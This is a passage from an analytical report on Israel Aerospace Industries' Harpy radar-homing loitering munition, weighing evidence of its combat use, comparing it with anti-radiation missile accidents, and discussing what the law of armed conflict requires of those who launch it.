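IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for Harpy in its October 2025 brochure, but names no war, date or customer. When the company announced its American partnership in June 2026, its executives called their long-range loitering munitions "combat-proven" and Palladyne's chief executive described decades of use in combat, according to Chomsky in *Palladyne AI and IAI partner to manufacture and market combat-proven loitering munitions*. They did not name an operation either.

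The 2026 statements cover Harop as well as Harpy, so they could be true even if Harpy had never destroyed a radar in war. But the brochure is only about Harpy, so IAI is presumably referring to some operation.

Harop's record is much easier to trace than Harpy's. Azerbaijan used Harop against Armenian forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) mentions the many videos of Harops and Turkish drones striking air defences there. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* singles out Harop's role in a strike on an S-300 missile site. Harpy has no camera to record such videos, which may be one reason its record is so obscure.

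Bode and Watts, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, say it is unclear whether armed forces have ever fielded weapons such as Harpy in an autonomous mode. IAI advertises only an autonomous mode for Harpy, so any combat use was probably autonomous, but such use is unconfirmed.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The best candidate for a recent Harpy strike is India's attack on Pakistani air defences on 8 May 2025. India's defence ministry said that its forces had targeted radars at several locations and that an air-defence system at Lahore was out of action, but it did not name the weapon.

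Several Indian publications reported that India had used Harpy. Organiser, a partisan news outlet, published *Harpy drones used by India to target Pakistan defence systems* (2025) on the same day. The Economic Times ran a nearly identical headline, which appears in a press digest from DRDO, India's defence research agency. *SILENT WINGS OVER VERMILION SKIES*, a think-tank brief by Pradhan (2025), also names Harpy among the munitions India used, although its summary refers to their "possible use".

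Other evidence points to Harop. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 25 Harops and to be collecting their debris, according to The War Zone's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025). A press clipping in another DRDO digest (2025) quotes unnamed official sources as saying that Harops attacked air defences in Karachi and Lahore. The Indian government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), credits "loitering munitions" with destroying radars and missile systems but does not specify a type.

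The evidence that India used Harop at Lahore is stronger than the evidence for Harpy, because Pakistani officials and Indian sources both named Harop. India may have used Harpy as well, but the reports that name it do not explain how the weapon was identified, and much of Organiser's description closely resembles the manufacturer's sales text.

Debris might not show whether the weapon was a Harpy or a Harop, because the Harpy NG shares Harop's airframe and a wing or tail section could look the same. The nose would be more useful, since Harop carries a camera there and Harpy carries a radar seeker. It is not publicly known whether India has the NG or only the original Harpy, which has a different shape.

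Even proof that a munition had homed on a radar might not show that it was a Harpy. According to The War Zone, Harop can also carry a radar seeker and attack radar sites by itself, though IAI's Harop brochure describes a camera and an operator instead.

None of these accounts describes an attack on the wrong radar. A social media post in The War Zone's article shows debris from a strike on a cricket stadium in Rawalpindi and attributes it to a Harop, but The War Zone warned that such claims were unconfirmed. If a Harop came down there, air defences could have shot it down on its way somewhere else, so the location alone does not show its intended target.

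### Israel and Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked many Iranian radars in June 2025, but there is no good evidence that it used Harpy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) attributes the strikes on early-warning radars to Israeli Air Force aircraft, mainly fighters. IAI's own account of how its products performed in the war lists interceptors, radars, satellites and reusable drones, but neither Harpy nor Harop.

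Distance may explain this. Tehran is about 1,500 km from Israel, and a Harpy NG can fly about 1,080 km, so Israel would have needed to launch it from a ship or from land much closer to Iran.

Such a launch cannot be ruled out. OSMP's *Iran-Israel conflict June 2025*, an online archive of photographed munitions, includes a single-use attack drone that Israeli forces had purportedly built inside Iran. The archive's notes do not identify it as a Harpy. The archive has only 39 images from the whole conflict, and weapons that left no photographed debris would not appear in it.

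The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute examined more than 35 videos released by the American military and found that drones had helped destroy at least three Iranian radars. It attributes most of the footage to large, reusable American drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper. The videos contain little information about Israel's weapons, and the American military chose which ones to publish.

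RUSI's *Clear Warning* describes reports of American and Israeli drone use in the 2026 war as "elusive" and notes that armed forces have reasons to withhold details of their losses. This point is about reusable drones, but Harpy's users could have similar reasons for secrecy.

### Why does a lack of reports prove so little?

Harpy's users may not know what it hit. The munition has no camera and destroys itself. Bode and Watts list a communication range and a datalink upgrade for assigning targets, but no public source describes Harpy reporting back what it hit. A hostile radar going quiet doesn't confirm a hit, because its crew may have switched it off. If Harpy hit a weather radar instead, its users might assume it had found no target.

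The attacked side may not reveal the mistake either. A government at war has good reason to hide damage to its radars, and investigators who find fragments at a civilian site could wrongly blame a Harop or a missile.

The number of Harpy attacks is also unknown. If, hypothetically, one attack in 20 hit the wrong radar, there would still be a 60% chance of no mistakes in ten attacks (0.95¹⁰). The chance of no mistakes would fall below 5% only after 59 attacks, and someone would have to check what each one had hit.

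The lack of reports is better evidence against some mistakes than others. If a Harpy destroyed a neutral country's airport radar, air traffic controllers would notice at once and the government would probably protest. A wrong hit inside a country already under heavy bombardment would be much easier to miss.

### Three incidents involving anti-radiation missiles

Anti-radiation missiles also home on radar signals, so their accidents offer some indirect evidence about Harpy. The table summarises three of them.

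| Incident | Fired at | Hit | Reported cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Worden, Gulf of Tonkin, 1972 | Reportedly North Vietnamese radars | An American warship | The missiles probably homed on the ship's radar | One sailor killed, several wounded |
| Near Sofia, Bulgaria, 1999 | A Yugoslav radar | A house | NATO: the radar switched off and the missile strayed | House destroyed, no injuries |
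| Near Najaf, Iraq, 2003 | A radar that had locked on to an American F-16 | That radar, which belonged to an American Patriot battery | The lock-on prompted the attack; the reason for the lock-on is unclear | Radar damaged or destroyed, no casualties |

The Worden case is the least certain of the three. Secondary histories of the Vietnam War report that American aircraft accidentally hit the ship with two Shrikes, an early type of anti-radiation missile. The usual explanation is that the missiles followed the ship's radar, but without an investigator's findings this is still an inference. It is plausible because Shrike's simple seeker could do little more than steer towards a signal in the right frequency band.

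NATO gave a clearer explanation for a HARM missile that destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, the Bulgarian capital, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, a Yugoslav ground radar locked on to a NATO jet, and the pilot fired the missile in self-defence. NATO's spokesman said it strayed after the radar had shut down. Nobody was in the house, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*.

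NATO was still investigating when it gave this explanation. Analysts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times speculated that Yugoslav forces had provoked the shot near the border and switched off the radar on purpose. If so, they exploited a weakness in the missile to cause trouble between NATO and a friendly neighbour, but the newspaper's report contains no evidence of such a plan.

The house was 30 or 40 miles from the border, depending on the report. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* (2020) gives the missile's range as "30 plus miles", and Scharre and Horowitz give about 90 km (56 miles). A HARM fired over Yugoslavia could therefore have reached the house, but only by flying much of its maximum range. Bulgarian officials initially said that the aircraft had entered Bulgarian airspace, which would have shortened the flight. According to NATO, the missile kept flying without a signal.

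Other missiles also landed in Bulgaria. Hansard's *HL Deb 07 June 1999 vol 601 c141WA* (1999), a British parliamentary record, lists six in all during the conflict. NATO admitted that five had come from its aircraft in error, and the British government believed that the sixth was Yugoslav. The record does not specify how many were anti-radiation missiles.

In the Patriot incident, by contrast, the missile hit the radar that the pilot had fired at. On 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a HARM. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* cites US Central Command as saying that the missile damaged the radar, while FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that the missile destroyed it.

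The pilot had reason to be afraid, because a Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado a day earlier, killing both crew members (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). The press accounts do not establish whether the F-16 pilot mistook the Patriot for an Iraqi system or recognised it and fired anyway. Central Command called the two incidents "separate and distinct" but said it was considering changes to its procedures.

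The Patriot's crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the main battery, according to a defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

### What carries over to Harpy?

Of these problems, mistaking a friendly radar for an enemy one applies most directly to Harpy. If the usual explanation of the Worden case is right, Shrike could home on an American ship's radar because nothing in the signal identified the ship as American. Harpy should be more selective than a weapon that follows any signal in the right band, because it compares signals with an emitter library. But it could still attack a friendly ship whose radar matched an entry in that library.

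The Patriot case shows why human target selection should not be trusted too much. The pilot had a particular radar to fire at, which Harpy's crew may not, and still hit an American one. However, the pilot had to decide quickly while apparently in danger of being shot down. The people planning a Harpy attack should have more time to check which friendly radars are nearby. Harpy also does not need to defend itself, so a friendly radar that locked on to it would not provoke an attack unless the radar's signal matched one in Harpy's library.

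Pilots, unlike Harpy, can also ask for help. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Lambeth, who reported that Patriot radars locked on to several other allied aircraft in Iraq. Some crews frantically radioed airborne controllers, asking them to make the battery break its lock. Operators might be able to warn Harpys that have the datalink upgrade, but no public source describes anyone doing so.

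At 1,200 km/h, a HARM travels another 3.3 km in the ten seconds after its target shuts down, and it cannot circle back. Harpy is much slower and is said to abort its dive if the signal disappears, so it is unlikely to hit something dozens of kilometres from its target.

But a Harpy that aborts an attack poses a risk that a HARM does not, because it could go on to attack a different radar. The missile near Sofia hit a house by chance, whereas a Harpy that lost its target would resume searching for radars with its warhead intact and perhaps hours of fuel left.

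A Harpy circling at 15,000 feet over the Yugoslav border, 40 miles (64 km) from the house, would have had Sofia well within its radio horizon of about 280 km, although mountains might have blocked some signals. If it had identified a civilian radar there as a target, and if IAI had not limited its attacks to the search area, a Harpy NG could have reached the city in about half an hour.

A mistaken attack by Harpy would probably do less damage than one by HARM. The Los Angeles Times reports that HARM carries a 145-pound (66 kg) warhead, more than four times as heavy as the 15 kg warhead usually reported for Harpy. Harpy's warhead could still wreck an antenna and kill people working beside it.

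These incidents cannot give an error rate for either weapon, because they are three known accidents from an unknown number of attacks. All three harmed Americans or a country friendly to NATO, which made them hard to hide. A HARM that missed its target and landed in an empty Yugoslav field would probably not have made the news. Even a reliable error rate for HARM would not apply to Harpy, because a HARM flies for a few minutes towards a radar its crew has already detected, so it has far fewer chances than Harpy to find the wrong one.

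## What must the people who launch Harpy check, and what reduces the risk?

Harpy's users make their targeting decisions before launch, so they must make their legal judgments then too. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on the people who plan and order an attack, however little control they have over the weapon after launch. Armed forces do not appear to have published the instructions they give their Harpy crews, so it is unknown how they apply these rules in practice.

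### The rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Among Harpy's listed users, China and South Korea are parties to it, but Israel, India and Turkey are not. Countries outside the treaty are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally required. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has compiled a numbered list of customary rules. Governments do not accept all of the ICRC's wording, but they widely accept the basic duties in this table.

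| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | Articles 48 and 52 | 7 |
| Do not launch indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | 11 |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality) | Article 51(5)(b) | 14 |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
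| Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit | Article 57(2)(c) | 20 |

A military objective must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage at the time. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

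Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, calls the essence of the proportionality rule uncontroversial. The rule is difficult to apply to Harpy because people have to do so hours before anyone knows which radar the munition will attack.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it. On this view, commanders must make sure that any strike the weapon could carry out while active would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever in the area it happens. The ICRC campaigns for limits on these weapons and acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. But Harpy's users seem to have no other time to make this assessment.

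The people who launch Harpy must consider everywhere it could attack, which may be a larger area than the one it searches. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. By that standard, someone who had read only IAI's brochure could not lawfully launch a Harpy, because the brochure does not explain which signals Harpy would treat as a match.

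The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet. If users learn an hour after launch that a civilian radar has started transmitting nearby, they have no publicly known way to recall the munition. They could argue that the law requires only feasible precautions and that none remain. The ICRC answers that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse them from precautions that another weapon would have allowed, so the rules may require them to choose the other weapon.

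After launch, the users' only remaining precaution may be to warn a civilian radar's operators to switch it off, since Harpy reportedly aborts its attack when the signal stops. The warning would reveal the attack, and switching off the radar could endanger aircraft if air traffic controllers rely on it. No public source describes anyone trying this.

### An isolated missile-guidance radar

Suppose the target is a radar that guides surface-to-air missiles in a desert, 30 km from the nearest village. The ICRC counts military radars as military objectives by nature, like tanks and warships, so the radar's legal status is unlikely to change during Harpy's flight. Before launch, planners can check that no civilian or friendly radar within Harpy's reach has a similar signal and that only soldiers are likely to be near the target.

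The value of destroying a radar can change more quickly. The ICRC accepts that when loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger air operation, planners may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole operation. Destroying a radar could save several crews if bombers are due to pass over in the next hour. If Harpy finds the radar five hours after the bombers have returned to base, the advantage may be much smaller, though the radar would still threaten later flights.

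A truck-mounted radar travelling at 40 km/h could also reach the village in 45 minutes. And if a ceasefire began while Harpy was in the air, the radar's crew might think they were safe and switch the radar back on.

### A dual-use air surveillance radar

The second case is a radar that feeds both an air-defence network and an air traffic control centre. If the armed forces built it for air defence and share the data with civilian controllers, it is probably a military objective by nature. If it is an airport radar whose data the armed forces have started to use, it is a military objective only because of that use and only while it lasts. When attackers are in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it is civilian.

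Planners who have studied a particular radar may be able to determine its status, but they cannot do so for every radar of the same type, and Harpy would treat them all alike.

They must also estimate the danger to air traffic from losing the radar, which depends on how many aircraft are overhead and whether the controllers have another radar. The ICRC includes indirect harm in the proportionality assessment if planners could reasonably have foreseen it, no matter how far away or how much later it occurs. The rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so a collision would count but a flight delay alone would not.

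If a government at war has closed its airspace, the danger would be small, but the government could reopen the airspace while Harpy is still circling. The armed forces could also stop using the radar's data, and Harpy would still attack because the radar's signal would stay the same.

### A military radar beside a hospital

A military radar beside a hospital is still a military objective, but the likely harm to patients and staff may make an attack on it unlawful. Article 58 requires defenders to avoid placing military objectives near densely populated areas, as far as feasible. Even if the defenders ignore this, the attackers must still meet their own duties towards civilians under Article 51(8).

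If planners know about both the radar and the hospital, they can weigh the military advantage against the expected harm. Harpy's warhead is small, so the harm depends heavily on how far the radar is from the hospital. Attacking a radar 300 m away might be proportionate, but attacking one on the hospital's roof would probably be excessive unless the radar was exceptionally important. Planners could also wait for the radar to move, or use a weapon with an operator.

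None of this is possible if the radar arrives after launch. A crew could park it beside the hospital, or doctors could open a field hospital in a building next to the radar. Harpy would receive the same signal in either case.

### Can anyone judge proportionality for a radar nobody has found?

One argument for Harpy's legality is that users can restrict what it might attack enough to foresee the result. They can load the signatures of only a few distinctive missile-guidance radars, choose a surveyed area where no civilians live and keep the mission short. Almost any radar that matches should then be a lawful target. CCW GGE (2019), a working paper for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, states that the effects of autonomous systems in general can be made more predictable by limiting their task, environment, time and area.

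Some legal writers also deny that autonomous weapons are always unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the duty to distinguish civilians from lawful targets. In a 2015 debate among international lawyers, Sebastian Wuschka argued that using such weapons would necessarily violate the proportionality rule. *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), a reply on Völkerrechtsblog, agreed that people could not yet leave the proportionality judgment to a machine, but disputed that this made every use unlawful.

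Another contributor to Völkerrechtsblog concluded that Harpy did not qualify as autonomous. The contributor also found that using a weapon that cannot assess proportionality itself does not inherently violate the law. This seems right for Harpy, since people can assess proportionality before launch.

But when people launch Harpy against an undiscovered radar, they don't know where it is or exactly when the strike will happen. The location determines who is near the radar, and the timing affects the military value of destroying it. The ICRC accepts that users of autonomous weapons cannot assess the expected civilian harm or military advantage in specific terms, so it wants them to make sure that any possible strike would be proportionate.

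Planners can partly avoid the problem by judging the worst possible strike. If even that strike would be proportionate, they do not need to know which one will happen. The judgment is difficult when most possible strikes are harmless but a few are not.

Suppose a hostile radar could be at any of 20 sites. Nineteen are empty desert, and a strike at the twentieth would probably kill ten people in a clinic. If every site is equally likely, the average harm is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 deaths, which a commander might find acceptable. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander would have to judge the strike beside the clinic separately. If ten deaths would be excessive, the commander could not launch unless something kept Harpy away from that site.

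The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, which does not clearly settle the matter. The ICRC's approach is safer, because a commander who uses averages could make almost any site acceptable by adding enough empty desert to the search area. But the ICRC's approach only works if planners can identify every place where a matching radar might be. They may be able to do that in a small desert area, but probably not around towns, where a truck can stop almost anywhere.

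### Which precautions help most?

Voss argues in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that targeting checks depend on intelligence, and this applies to every check before a Harpy launch. Planners need the current positions and signals of hostile, friendly, neutral and civilian radars. They can ask their own forces about friendly radars, and airports and weather services have little reason to hide theirs. Ships and mobile radars are harder to keep track of. If planners finish a survey two hours before launch, it will be eight hours old at the end of a six-hour mission.

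Shorter missions greatly reduce the area that planners must check for approaching ships. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 37 km in an hour. To be sure that no such ship will enter a search area with a 20 km radius during a one-hour mission, planners must check everything within 57 km of its centre. For a six-hour mission, they must check everything within about 242 km, an area 18 times as large.

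However, a radar crew can more easily outlast a short mission by not transmitting. Users could presumably shorten a mission by loading less fuel, but no source describes this.

Halving the radius of the search area cuts its size to a quarter, but this reduces the risk much less if Harpy can attack radars outside the search area. In that case, flying lower might help more, because it brings the radio horizon closer. From 500 m, the area within the horizon would be about a tenth as large as from 15,000 feet (about 4,600 m), but still about 25,000 square kilometres. Harpy would also detect fewer hostile radars from the lower altitude.

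The most dependable precaution is probably to leave out of the emitter library every type of radar that civilians, neutral countries or the users' own forces operate, since this does not require anyone to know where those radars are. Harpy should then ignore them unless their signals happen to match another entry. However, the enemy could keep using the same types without fear of Harpy. This precaution also does not protect the hospital, because users want to destroy the radar beside it.

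### What would an operator with a camera add?

An IAI source told Vayu Aerospace that having a human operator in Harop's attacks meant "greatly avoiding collateral damage", and that Harop's ability to abort seconds before impact significantly reduces such damage. IAI was promoting Harop and gave no figures, but it also makes Harpy, which lacks both features.

An operator would help most in the hospital case and much less in the dual-use case, since an operator cannot tell from a picture of an antenna who uses its data. The operator must also have time to look and good reason to question the system's suggestions. Bode and Watts warn that human control over loitering munitions may become "more nominal than meaningful" as machines take over more of the targeting.

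However, the weapon then depends on a datalink, which an enemy can jam. IAI advertises that Harop is immune to GNSS jamming, but that claim covers satellite navigation, not the operator's link. If the link fails, the munition must either abandon the attack or continue without supervision. If it continues, an enemy could remove the safeguard by jamming the link.

Distance also limits supervision. Harop's datalink has a reported range of 200 km. Over flat ground, a ground station that far away would lose its direct line of sight to the munition once the munition dropped below about 2,350 m. A munition diving at 225 knots would then take roughly 20 seconds to reach the ground. To stop an attack in those last seconds, the operator would need a relay, such as an aircraft, or a station closer to the target.

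These drawbacks may justify using Harpy against an isolated battery in heavy jamming. They justify it less near a town, especially for an armed force that owns both weapons, because customary law requires users, where feasible, to choose the means that minimise civilian harm.

### Proposed limits

The ICRC, like Bode and Watts, wants governments to adopt binding limits on autonomous weapons. The last column compares their proposals with what is publicly known about Harpy.

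| Subject | ICRC | Bode and Watts | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature | Depends on the emitter library |
| Time and place | Limits on duration and area | Controls on duration and area | Fuel limits the duration; no confirmed limit on where it can attack |
| Civilians | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | No autonomous use in populated areas | Depends on where users send it |
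| Number of attacks | A limit for each weapon | No specific limit | One per munition, though a battery holds dozens |
| Human control | Supervision and deactivation where feasible; otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Real-time human control over specific targeting decisions | No publicly known recall; reportedly self-destructs if it finds no target |
| Machine learning | Ban on unpredictable weapons, which probably include some that use it | Ban on its use in targeting | No good evidence that Harpy uses it |

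Harpy might satisfy the ICRC's proposal on human control by destroying itself, but only if human supervision was not feasible. IAI would struggle to argue that supervision is technically impossible, because operators can supervise IAI's Harop. Users might still argue that jamming made supervision impractical in a particular operation.

Bode and Watts's demand for real-time control, taken literally, would rule out using Harpy anywhere. But their separate limit on use in populated areas suggests they might accept some use elsewhere.

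None of these proposals is binding. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the opponents included Russia and the United States, where Palladyne AI hopes to sell Harpy. ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome. A group of government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

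GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the expert group, would probably cover Harpy. Under its definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person set its target parameters, so Harpy's preloaded library would not exempt it. The draft also recommends keeping such weapons within a "defined perimeter", so it would be important for IAI to show that Harpy can reject radars outside its search area.

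The experts agreed on a later version in September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that this version had lost important paragraphs, so the perimeter recommendation may not be in it.
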